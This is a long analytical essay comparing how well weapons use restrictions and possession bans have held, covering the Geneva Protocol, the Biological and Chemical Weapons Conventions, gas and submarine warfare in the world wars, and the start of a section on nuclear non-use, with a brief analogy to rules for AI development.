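# Durability of use restrictions compared with possession bans in weapons control

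## What the two kinds of rule forbid and how durability can be judged

International agreements restrain weapons in two main ways. A use restriction forbids states to use a weapon, or to use it in certain ways, but lets them build and keep it. The usual model is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed gas and germ warfare. A possession ban forbids states to develop, produce, acquire or keep the weapon at all. The usual model is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972. Both treaties remain in force, and states have broken both. Italy and Iraq used gas in war, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme while a party to the BWC.

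Whether use restrictions or possession bans have held better, and why, matters to anyone drafting a new rule, including rules for artificial intelligence. A limit on what an AI system may do without human approval is somewhat like a use restriction, and a halt on building more capable systems is somewhat like a possession ban. If use restrictions have the better record with weapons, that would seem to favour limiting what AI systems may do over halting the development of more capable ones. Whether they do depends on what each treaty forbade and on what it means for a rule to hold.

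### The Geneva Protocol

The Protocol was a response to the First World War, in which gas caused more than 100,000 deaths and over a million casualties, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Its text, barely a page long, bans the parties from using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials and devices in war, and extends the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare". The drafters were writing a rule of warfare rather than a disarmament treaty, and the text does not mention development, production, storage or verification, meaning the inspections, data exchanges and monitoring that parties use to check each other's compliance.

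Governments considered restricting the production of poison gas but gave up on it and settled for a rule on use, which they could agree on. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces the debate through the records of the League of Nations. In 1920 the League's military advisers held that limits on peacetime production would not stop anyone using gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani argued that year that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. A subcommittee at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 added that several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. When the United States proposed at Geneva in 1925 to ban the export of war gases, other delegations objected that this would leave countries with chemical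 industries armed with gas and other countries without it.

The Protocol binds its parties only "as between themselves". Zanders reads that phrase as making the Protocol a contract, under which a victim may respond in kind once the other side breaks it, and states outside the treaty, colonies and insurgent groups have no protection. Many governments spelled this out when they joined. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would stop binding it towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies ignored the prohibition. NTI lists Britain, the Soviet Union, China and Iraq among the many states with reservations of the same form. When Democratic Kampuchea joined in 1983, it still reserved the right to consider that the Protocol had "ipso facto ceased to be binding" towards such an enemy, in the words of the notice in the United Nations' *Protocol for the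 Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*. That wording lets the injured state decide that the enemy has broken the Protocol without confirmation from a court or inspector.

A declaration of this kind is a no-first-use reservation. Germany, Switzerland and Mexico entered no reservations, while the Netherlands and the United States kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but promised never to use germ weapons against another party. Such reservations were still common enough that NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a guide to the treaty, describes the result as a no-first-use agreement. Many states have since withdrawn theirs, but the guide, which NTI stopped updating in April 2026, still lists 23 states with reservations, including China, India and the United States.

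The reservation affects what counts as a violation. If one country gasses another and the victim gasses it back for three years, the victim has not broken the Protocol, even if its shells kill just as many people. With the reservation, the Protocol is a conditional use rule, one that allows a weapon in some circumstances and forbids it in others. The condition is reciprocity, meaning that each side obeys because, and for as long as, the other does. The reservation also presupposes a stockpile, since a state with no gas cannot retaliate in kind.

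The scope of the rule was also disputed. The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and argued that the Protocol did not cover them. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that international law forbade the use of all chemical agents in war. When the United States ratified the Protocol in 1975, the Ford administration renounced the first use of tear gas in war, except in cases such as controlling rioting prisoners and rescuing pilots from behind enemy lines. Whether Vietnam counts as a breach depends on which reading of the Protocol one accepts.

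### The Biological Weapons Convention

Under Article I of the BWC, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers any weapon, equipment or means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. Parties had nine months from the treaty's entry into force in March 1975 to destroy what they held or convert it to peaceful use.

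The words "never in any circumstances" mean that the obligation does not depend on reciprocity. Each state commits itself separately, as Zanders points out, so one party's cheating does not release the others. A party may still withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that discovers a rival's secret arsenal can therefore lawfully rearm, but only after giving notice and waiting three months.

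The purpose test in Article I solves the problem that defeated the negotiators of the 1920s. League committees developed the test in the years after the Protocol, and lawyers now call it the general purpose criterion. A vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a flask of anthrax bacteria, but holding tonnes of the same strain is unlawful unless someone can show a peaceful need for that much. Because the test does not depend on a list of agents, it covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972. The drawback is that finding the bacteria does little to establish a violation, since somebody must also judge what they are for. The BWC provides no inspectors to make that judgment. It has no formal verification regime, as NTI notes, only voluntary exchanges of information and a right to complain to the UN Security Council.

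Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not list "use" among the acts it forbids. For that the drafters relied on the Geneva Protocol, which "had prohibited only the use" of such weapons, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' summary *Biological Weapons Convention*. In practice the omission seems harmless, because a state cannot use what it does not have. But it left a party to both treaties that had a no-first-use reservation to the Protocol still claiming, on paper, a right to retaliate with weapons it had promised never to own.

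In 1996 Iran proposed adding a ban on use to the Biological Weapons Convention, according to a UN press release in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Fourth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (1996). The other parties took note of the proposal but addressed the issue by agreeing on an interpretation of the existing text. They declared in the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I" and that reservations about retaliation are "totally incompatible" with the convention's ban. A paper of the seventh BWC Review Conference gives the same interpretation of Article I, whose wording has not changed.

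A possession ban includes a use restriction, but not vice versa. A state could stockpile biological weapons for twenty years without hurting anyone, which would violate the Biological Weapons Convention but not the Geneva Protocol.

### Other rules on the same scale

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 explicitly bans both possession and use. Article I, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty* page, forbids parties "under any circumstances" to make, keep or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations for using them. The convention treats tear gas differently, allowing police to have it but forbidding parties to use it as a method of warfare.

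Nuclear weapons have a possession ban with a large exemption. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the 1968 text, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The exemption covers the states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. No general treaty forbids nuclear use. The closest is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, which bans both use and possession. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that 101 countries had joined or were joining, including none of the nine that have nuclear weapons.

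| Rule | Use | Possession | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Forbidden in war between parties; for many of them, first use only | Free | None |
| Nuclear non-use (since 1945) | No general treaty; a practice of restraint | Not part of the practice | None |
| NPT (1968) | Not covered | Forbidden, except to five states | IAEA safeguards on the states without weapons |
| BWC (1972) | Forbidden by interpretation | Forbidden, subject to the purpose test | No formal regime |
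| CWC (1993) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Declarations and inspections |

### Four measures of durability

Durability is how well states keep obeying a rule over time and under pressure. It can be measured in at least four ways, which sometimes give different results.

The simplest measure of durability is the time to the first serious breach, which is the number of years from when a rule takes effect until a party violates it on a militarily significant scale. This measure can easily mislead, because a single early offender gives a low score to a rule that everyone else obeys. A state that joins with a forbidden programme already running, and never shuts it down, brings the score close to zero.

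A better guide to ordinary behaviour is the share of real opportunities in which the rule held. An opportunity is an occasion on which a party could have broken the rule and had some reason to. If there were *n* opportunities and states broke the rule on *b* of them, the share is 1 − *b*/*n*. The difficulty is deciding what counts towards *n*. Luxembourg is a party to the Geneva Protocol, but the fact that it has not used poison gas is not evidence that the Protocol works. For a use restriction, the natural unit is a war in which a party had the weapon and stood to gain from using it. For a possession ban, it is a state with the means to build the weapon and an enemy or ambition that made it attractive. Those conditions can last for decades, so the analyst has to decide whether thirty years of abstention count as one success or thirty.

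Neither figure shows whether a breach involved a few canisters or a whole campaign, so the scale of the worst breach should be recorded separately. For breaches of a use restriction, one can count the dead and injured. A secret stockpile causes no casualties, so its scale has to be measured in tonnes, staff, or the number of people it could kill. There is no agreed way to weigh potential deaths against actual ones, which is probably the greatest weakness in any comparison of the two kinds of rule.

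The last measure of durability is whether a rule recovers after a breach. The offender may stop or continue, and other states may go back to obeying the rule or treat it as no longer binding. The date of the first violation doesn't show whether a rule can survive being broken.

Two hypothetical rules show how much the choice matters. Each lasts fifty years and faces twenty opportunities, ten in each half of the period.

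| Measure | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | Two, in years 10 and 12 | Six, between years 30 and 48 |
| Time to first breach | 10 years | 30 years |
| Share of opportunities in which it held | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Worst breach | 50,000 dead | 500 dead |
| Recovery | No breach in the last 38 years | Breaches still occurring near the end |

Rule B lasted longer before failing, and its worst failure was a hundredth the size of Rule A's. Rule A held more often and recovered after it was broken. Someone who mainly fears a single catastrophe will prefer Rule B, while Rule A will appeal to those who want a norm that survives violations.

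The judgement also depends on when it is made. An observer in year 25 would have seen A hold in eight of ten opportunities and B in all ten, and would have had no reason to doubt that B was the stronger rule. The real treaties differ in age by a similar margin. By the end of 2026, the Geneva Protocol had been in force for 98 years, the BWC for 51 and the CWC for 29.

### States choose which weapons to ban

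States tend to accept possession bans on weapons they value little, but only limits on use for weapons they want to keep.

Biological weapons are the clearest case. According to Zanders, bacteriologists advising the League in 1924 had difficulty seeing any military value in typhus, cholera or plague because an attacker could neither measure nor confine the spread, though they warned that science might change this. The same attitude appeared in the negotiations of 1969 to 1971, when Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone and the Soviet Union wanted to include chemical weapons. The United States backed Britain, arguing that many states kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others would too. The U.S. Department of State wrote that biological weapons "presented less intractable problems". President Nixon made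 the same distinction in November 1969, when he renounced biological warfare unconditionally but only the *first* use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals.

The NPT's cut-off date exempted the five states that already had the bomb, and all nine states that now have nuclear weapons have stayed out of the newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

If a possession ban on germ weapons holds, their poor reputation may be part of the reason. The ban's failures are stronger evidence than its successes, because a ban that breaks on a weapon of doubtful value has failed a fairly easy test. This argument is limited because governments disagree about what a weapon is worth, and the State Department's history is the account of a country that wanted the separate treaty. The American case also combined two reasons, the value of chemical weapons and the lack of any way to check that others had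 given theirs up, and the second would have been an obstacle even for a weapon of middling value. It helps somewhat to compare each weapon under a use restriction alone with the same weapon under a possession ban. Germ weapons were under a use restriction alone until 1975 and chemical weapons until 1997, though the world also changed in the meantime.

### Secret possession is harder to see than use

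Use in war leaves casualties and witnesses, and the enemy has every motive to publicise it, whereas a state can keep a stockpile out of sight. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, the Polish delegate who got germ warfare into the Geneva Protocol, told the 1925 conference that germ weapons could be made more cheaply and easily than gas and "with absolute secrecy".

Unequal detection can greatly distort the figures. Suppose outsiders eventually learn of nine in ten uses of a weapon but only three in ten secret arsenals. A record of nine uses and three arsenals would then mean that states had broken each rule ten times. When breaches are missed, the first may also appear to have come later than it did, and the worst may go unrecorded. Recovery is hard to judge too, because a programme that has stopped looks much like one that has become better hidden. On this account, the known record makes possession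 bans look more durable than they are. The bias should be greater for the BWC than for the NPT, whose safeguards give inspectors at least a chance of detecting a breach.

Other errors make possession bans look less durable than they are. Governments accuse rivals of programmes that do not exist, and the purpose test makes this easier because the same fermenter can make vaccine or a weapon. There are also more ways to violate a possession ban. A state can violate the BWC by developing an agent it never produces or by failing to destroy an old stock, and the Geneva Protocol forbids neither. Scoring each of these as equal to a gas attack makes possession bans appear to fail constantly.

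## How limits on use fared in war: gas, submarines and bombing

Gas attacks leave survivors who can describe them, so the record of how well the rules against gas held is fairly complete, at least for large wars. Most of it comes from six wars between 1915 and 1988.

| War | Whom the gas rules bound | Could the victim reply with gas? | Penalty for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1915–18 | Nearly all the major powers | Yes, within five months | Gas in return, then a ban on German gas in the peace treaty |
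| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Both sides | No | None beyond the sanctions already imposed for the invasion |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | China only | Hardly at all | Protests, and an American threat that came to nothing |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | Egypt only | No | None |
| United States in Vietnam, 1961–70 | Neither side | No | An adverse vote in the UN General Assembly |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Both sides | Not on a comparable scale | UN investigations and condemnation, no sanctions |

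After 1918, the states that heavily used chemical weapons in war did so against enemies who could not retaliate with them on a similar scale. The main European powers of the Second World War could all retaliate with gas, and none of them waged gas warfare on the others.

### Gas from Ypres to the Iran–Iraq War

Governments agreed to restrict gas weapons before anyone had an effective one. In a declaration at The Hague in 1899, they promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. All the major powers except the United States and Japan ratified it, according to *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, though it bound them only towards each other and stopped applying if a non-party joined the war. A separate Hague rule forbade poison and poisoned weapons outright.

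On 22 April 1915 German troops at Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. The attack arguably complied with the declaration, which covered only projectiles. That wording seems to have had little to do with the German decision, although *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the American think tank CNAS that draws lessons from older weapons, calls it a loophole that Germany exploited. The fullest account, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), records that the high command first meant to put lethal gas in shells, and turned to cylinders because shells were scarce and it doubted that they could cover a large area.

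German gunners had already fired 3,000 irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and 18,000 at Bolimów in January 1915. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes the chemicals as ineffective in both attacks and presents gas cylinders as Germany's response to that failure. A declaration that covered cylinders would probably have changed nothing, since the outright ban on poison covered them and did not prevent their use.

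In the winter of 1914 chemists in London offered the British army an irritant for clearing dugouts. The army thought it mild enough to be legal but turned it down for fear that the Germans would copy the idea. After the German gas attack at Ypres, that reason for restraint was gone. The Allies decided within weeks to retaliate with gas, and Britain released chlorine at Loos in September. Some of it blew back over about 2,500 British soldiers. By July 1918 half the ammunition in a typical German divisional dump was gas.

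Gas did not win the First World War for either side. Once both sides had masks, it mostly wore troops down. British medical units in France recorded about 186,000 gas casualties, under 8 per cent of all battle casualties, and about 3 per cent of those gassed died. The generals of 1939 remembered gas as troublesome to handle and not especially deadly, which helps explain what they did later.

The first clear test of the Geneva Protocol came in Ethiopia. Italy had been a party since 1928, and Ethiopia joined on 20 September 1935, thirteen days before Italy invaded. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) notes that neither country appears to have entered a reservation. Italian aircraft dropped tear gas in December, then bombs of mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters skin and lungs. The bombs worked badly because soldiers learned to avoid the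 fragments, so from late January 1936 the Italians fitted spray tanks to their aircraft and flew in groups, covering troops, towns and pasture too widely for people to escape. Many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot or in sandals, which left their feet exposed. By a Soviet estimate, gas caused 15,000 of about 50,000 Ethiopian army casualties, though Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish reliable numbers. SIPRI concludes that the gas probably shortened the war without seriously affecting its outcome.

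Italy at first denied its gas attacks in Ethiopia. It then told the League of Nations that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid gas as a reprisal for other war crimes, and accused the Ethiopians of mutilating prisoners and firing expanding bullets. The Protocol set up no court that could rule on this claim. The League took decisions by consensus, and its two strongest members, Britain and France, wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. Italy did not officially admit the attacks until 1996.

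Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so it had no treaty obligation towards China. In October 1937 its army set up a field laboratory in Shanghai to find out how well the Chinese could protect themselves against gas, and it must soon have learned that they had little protection. In one engagement in July 1938, Japanese troops lit 18,000 candles of irritant smoke along nine kilometres of front to cover an infantry assault. At Ichang in October 1941, they bombed and shelled Chinese troops with blister agents. An American officer investigated reports of 1,600 gas casualties there, 600 of them fatal. After the war, Japanese officers freely admitted using irritants, which they considered legal because the effects were temporary. They denied using anything worse, though they had a strong motive to do so because a war crimes tribunal was approaching.

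In 1937 and 1938, China protested to the League of Nations about Japan's use of gas. In June 1942 President Roosevelt publicly promised "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if Japan went on gassing the Chinese. Japan continued, and two American officers inspected recent gas casualties near Hengyang in June 1944, but the United States did not retaliate. An ally's threat to retaliate seems to have protected China much less than its own stock of gas would have.

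Egypt intervened on the republican side of Yemen's civil war, and the royalists accused its air force of dropping gas from 1963 onwards. Egypt was a party to the Protocol but Yemen was not, so the contract that Zanders describes did not protect the victims. Investigators in the village of Al Kawma reported 28 casualties, including six dead children, and a British laboratory reportedly found traces of tear gas on the bomb fragments. Reports of mustard gas followed from 1965.

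Much of this evidence came from royalist commanders, their public relations firm in London, and sympathetic visitors, and SIPRI's 1971 history still classed the incidents as allegations. A later SIPRI fact sheet (1997) listed Yemen among the major cases of chemical warfare. Use is easier to detect than possession, but in a remote war with few neutral witnesses, a government can deny having used a weapon for years.

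Scholars still disagree about whether the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam counts as chemical warfare. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) lists Vietnam with Ethiopia, China and Iraq as a case of chemical weapons use, while the 1997 fact sheet leaves it out of its main cases.

One argument for including tear gas in a rule against gas is that armies in other wars used irritants first and lethal agents within months or a few years. This happened on the Western Front, in Ethiopia and probably in Yemen. The sequence may only mean that armies start with whatever they have available, and there is no good evidence that the United States went on to use lethal gas in Vietnam. Still, a rule against all gas is easier to enforce than a rule against some gases, because a soldier under attack cannot readily tell which kind he is breathing.

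Iraq's use of gas in its war with Iran was by far the largest since 1945. UN inspectors later put Iraqi production at about 130,000 chemical munitions, of which Iraq had used over 101,000. Both countries were parties to the Protocol. Iraq's no-first-use reservation did not permit the attacks, since Iraq used gas first and Iran had none when the war began. The UN sent investigators and the Security Council condemned the attacks, but the Council imposed no sanctions for them. The war did lead to a standing mechanism, created in 1987, under which the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use. Zanders notes that the Protocol was its legal basis. Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish population, whom the Protocol did not protect.

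The Protocol's record is poor by the measures of durability set out earlier. The first serious breach came less than eight years after it took effect, and the worst lasted for most of a decade. No offender faced much penalty for the use of gas itself. The case for the Protocol rests mainly on the Second World War, when its parties had the most gas and the strongest reasons to use it.

### Why the main belligerents withheld gas in the Second World War

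The Second World War ended with at least half a million tons of chemical weapons almost untouched. The main belligerents did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, even in a total war in which both sides burned cities, and even at moments when gas would have helped. Their restraint had nothing to do with general humanity, since Germany used poison gas to murder prisoners in its camps and Japan used gas throughout its war in China.

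Britain was one of several countries that came close to using gas. In 1940 it planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed, although it had reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol only the year before. SIPRI doubts that fear of German reprisals would have held the British back when their country was in mortal danger. Because the Germans never landed, Britain's restraint in 1940 is little evidence of how strong the rule was.

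Normandy is better evidence. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces there, later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach would have made the Allies lose their foothold. General Ochsner, the commander of Germany's chemical troops, also thought that using gas there would have favoured Germany. Germany had a six-month supply of chemical weapons and, unlike the Allies, had nerve gas.

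Fear of retaliation largely explains why Germany held back from using gas against the Allies. The Allies planned to answer any use of gas with two raids on German cities within 48 hours, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas. About 25 million Germans still had no gas mask in 1945. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that all sensible army people had considered gas "utterly insane" because of Allied air superiority. The Germans also wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve gas, so they feared a worse reply than the Allies could have delivered.

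Japan offers something close to a controlled comparison, because the same army, in the same years, gassed Chinese troops but almost never gassed American ones. Local commanders in desperate positions were responsible for the few exceptions, such as the use of hydrogen cyanide grenades on Guadalcanal in January 1943. When American bombers came within reach of the home islands in 1944, Japan withdrew its gas from the forward areas and declared that it would not use gas if its enemies also refrained. The comparison is imperfect because most of Japan's chemical stores and trained units were already in China, and shipping them to the Pacific islands under American attack would have been difficult. But deterrence fits the pattern well, and a treaty can't explain it, because neither Japan nor the United States was a party.

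Deterrence explains American behaviour in 1945 much less well. Germany had surrendered and Japan could barely strike back, although American intelligence analysts overestimated its gas capability and worried about reprisals against China. The army's Chemical Warfare Service estimated that gas dropped from B-29 bombers could cause five to ten million Japanese casualties. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff never seriously debated using gas first, and nobody put the question to President Truman.

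Poor preparation was a large part of the reason. By mid-July the planners had calculated that a gas campaign would need 1,139,000 bombs in its first month, but only 248,000 were in the Pacific. Making more would have diverted casings from incendiary bombs, which had already burned much of Tokyo. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1941, when the German advance overran its forward chemical stores. But poor preparation does not explain why rich countries that expected gas warfare had not prepared to wage it.

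In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas, submarines and city bombing in the Second World War. He argued that military culture largely decided which limits held, meaning the beliefs about how to fight that a service has built into its training, plans and equipment. Armies had no established role for gas, so they saw mainly its difficulties. The Royal Air Force had organised itself around strategic bombing and the German submarine arm around attacks on shipping, so both looked for reasons to drop the limits on their preferred weapon.

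The documents that SIPRI collected support Legro on gas. American theatre commanders refused to give up shipping space for chemical stores, and a German expert recalled that most generals neither understood chemical warfare nor tried to. Frederic Brown, whose study of American policy SIPRI relies on heavily, concluded that the failure to absorb gas into the armed services mattered more than fear of retaliation. It is hard to tell what caused this culture. Officers may have disliked gas because they thought it dishonourable, or because masks had made it a poor weapon. If masks were the reason, culture adds little to an ordinary judgement of military value.

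Some historians give more weight to individual leaders. Roosevelt hated gas, and American planners assumed he would reject any proposal to use it first. Hitler had been exposed to British mustard gas in 1918 and is said to have opposed using gas for most of the Second World War. But American policy did not change after Roosevelt died in April 1945. Hitler's aversion was also unreliable by the end. According to Speer, he suggested in autumn 1944 that gas might stop the Soviet advance, and dropped the idea when none of his generals supported it.

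Richard Price emphasized stigma in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). A taboo is a prohibition that people obey because they think the act is wrong in itself, whatever it would gain. Price argued that the Hague declaration had already set gas apart from other weapons, so any government wanting to use it had to justify itself in a way that it did not for high explosive. Clear signs of this include Churchill calling gas an "odious weapon" while threatening to use it, and Italy and Japan lying about having used it.

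Those lies also show the limits of the stigma, which was strong enough to make governments hide their gas attacks but too weak to stop them when the victim could not retaliate. American opposition to gas was weakening too. In September 1944, 23 per cent of respondents in one poll favoured gassing Japanese cities, and in June 1945, 40 per cent in another would have accepted gas if it reduced American casualties. SIPRI gives no details of the samples, and the questions differed, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. After nearly four years of war, most of those polled still did not favour gas.

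No single explanation covers every case. Fear of retaliation best explains why Germany did not use gas in 1944 and why Japan used it against China but not the United States. Lack of preparation and the military's limited interest in gas better explain why the United States did not use it in 1945. Stigma and personal aversion seem to have mattered mostly by discouraging armies from adopting gas.

The Protocol probably worked in the same indirect way. SIPRI found the legal constraint "virtually irrelevant" to wartime decisions because other constraints were much stronger, but credited it with slowing the acceptance of gas as a standard weapon between the wars. If that is right, the greatest success of a use restriction depended partly on states building fewer gas weapons, and training with them less, than the Protocol allowed. It also depended on states having enough gas weapons to deter each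 other.

### Submarines, cities and the trouble with conditions

The same governments that withheld gas broke two other limits within the war's first year or so. Both were conditional use rules that allowed the weapon but restricted its targets or the manner of attack.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 held submarines to the old rule for surface warships attacking merchant ships. A 1936 protocol restated the rule and was open to all states, and Germany joined that year. Unless a merchant ship refused to stop or resisted, a submarine had to put the passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was calm enough and land or another vessel was near.

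A surface cruiser could obey this rule without much danger, but a submarine is safe only while the enemy doesn't know where it is. To comply, it had to surface, signal, and wait for the merchant ship's crew to leave, and meanwhile the ship could radio for help or open fire. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a study of why weapons agreements succeed or fail, note that Germany had tried to follow similar rules early in the First World War and found its submarines vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. Everyone who signed in 1930 and 1936 could draw on that experience.

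A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. The captain had mistaken it for an armed ship and had acted against orders. Germany then loosened its restrictions in stages over the following year. The United States, which had championed the rule, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Dönitz and his predecessor as navy commander, Admiral Raeder, had broken the submarine rules. It declined to base either man's sentence on those violations, partly because the British and Americans had done much the same.

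Rules on bombing were even weaker. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade attacks on "undefended" towns, which meant little once aircraft could fly past the defences of any town. The Washington conference of 1921–22 left aircraft to a later meeting, as Zanders records, and no treaty on air warfare was in force in 1939. Roosevelt appealed to the belligerents on the first day of the war not to bomb civilians in unfortified cities, and Britain, France and Germany each promised to comply if their enemies did the same.

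Britain and Germany mostly kept the promise for almost a year. Then, one night in August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and according to Lamberth and Scharre, all restraint was gone. They conclude that rules are hard to keep when forces can break them by accident.

That account is right about the final step but overstates the earlier restraint. Germany had bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, and neither Poland nor the Netherlands could bomb German cities in return. After Rotterdam, Britain began attacking industrial targets in the Ruhr, where bombs that narrowly missed their targets hit houses. Both air forces were flying at night with poor navigation, so accidents were certain, and each side had to guess the other's intentions from where bombs fell. If the stray bombs had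 not fallen on London that August, others would probably have done so soon after.

The rule against gas also nearly failed by accident. A British raid on Kassel in October 1943 killed more than 5,000 people, most of whom suffocated in the firestorm, and the bodies turned such strange colours that the Germans at first assumed the RAF had dropped gas. They began preparing to retaliate, but German doctors carried out post-mortems and found that no gas had been used. No similar examination of a bombed street in London could have shown whether the pilot had meant to hit it.

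Governments could also prevent accidents with gas in a way they could not with bombers. Germany kept its chemical weapons inside its own borders so that no field commander could use them without permission. Early in the German invasion, Soviet commanders reportedly stopped their chemical units from laying even smoke screens, for fear of giving Germany a pretext. The submarine and bombing rules, by contrast, allowed crews to use the weapons every day and depended on them to stay within the limits each time.

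### Whether total bans outlast conditional ones

Lamberth and Scharre argue from such cases that states at war have mostly complied better with complete bans on a weapon than with rules that allow it in some circumstances. Enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on a simple line such as "no gas", and a weapon that is always forbidden attracts more stigma than one that is sometimes acceptable.

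The Second World War fits the idea that simple limits on use last better than complicated ones. The simple rule against using gas survived, while the complicated rules on submarines and bombing collapsed among the same belligerents in the same years. The comparison has some weaknesses, however.

Like the submarine rule, the rule against gas was conditional for every party with a no-first-use reservation. But it bound those parties until an enemy used gas first, which would have been hard to miss. Until then, soldiers did not have to judge whether the rule still applied. The submarine rule required a captain to judge the weather, the distance to land and the intentions of an unknown ship every time, while under threat of attack.

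The weapons also differed in military value. Submarines were Germany's best hope of defeating Britain, and in 1940 bombers were almost Britain's only way of hitting Germany. No country's strategy depended on gas. CNAS suggests that a total ban on submarines or military aircraft might have succeeded where regulation failed, but no case supports this, and the diplomacy of the time is evidence against it. The Washington treaty of 1922, which combined a ban on gas with limits on submarines, never took effect because France refused to ratify it over the submarine clauses. Governments may have written conditional rules for submarines and bombers because they would not give them up, and then broken the rules for the same reason. If so, the complexity of a rule would reflect the weapon's value as much as it caused the rule to fail.

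The First World War is also a difficult case for the argument. The Hague ban on poison was total, and it failed completely. Lamberth and Scharre describe the attack at Ypres as technically allowed because of the wording on projectiles, but elsewhere they cite gas in that war as an example of states violating a binding treaty. The use of gas supports their argument if the relevant rule was the narrow one on projectiles, but counts against it if the relevant rule was the ban on poison.

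CNAS's list of successes is the larger difficulty in judging whether use restrictions outlast possession bans. It includes the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons, all of which ban possession as well as use. The list therefore cannot show that a total ban on use would hold by itself. CNAS adds that the landmine and cluster munition treaties are less simple than they look, because their drafters put the exceptions into the definitions. It also grants that the United States and the Soviet Union kept to some very complicated arms treaties for years, which it attributes to the small number of parties and to the rules applying in peacetime.

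A narrower version of the claim holds despite these objections: limits on use last longer when soldiers can obey them without extra danger, when accidental breaches are unlikely, and when both sides can tell whether a breach has occurred. Total bans often meet these conditions, which would explain why they last longer on average, but a conditional rule can meet them too.

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons should be the cleanest modern test. It forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone, but lets states develop and keep them. Unlike the Hague declaration, it defines the weapons by what their designers intended rather than by a technical threshold such as the power of the beam. Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far, and it shows that a use restriction can last for decades without a ban on possession.

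The protocol was easy to obey, though, because governments lose almost nothing by doing so. CNAS points out that armies may still use dazzlers, which blind soldiers temporarily and have much the same effect in battle. The protocol has also had few real tests, since few commanders can have faced a situation where permanent blinding would have served them better than a dazzler or a bullet.

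## Nuclear non-use since 1945: archives and survey experiments

Governments have had much stronger reasons to use nuclear weapons than blinding lasers, yet no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. The only general treaty that forbids nuclear use, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, binds none of the nine states that have the weapons. On its face, non-use since 1945 is the best record of any limit on use. How much of that record is due to the limit depends on why governments held back, because a state that holds back only because it fears nuclear retaliation would do so without any rule.

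Wars against enemies without nuclear weapons are therefore the most informative cases. Historians can study them through minutes, planning papers and memoirs. Most of these documents are American, so they are better evidence of American restraint than of restraint in general.

### What American officials weighed in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Few American leaders of the 1950s expected nuclear restraint to last. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept nuclear use as soon as people could get hold of the weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) quotes him alongside Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who thought small nuclear weapons would inevitably gain "conventional" status.

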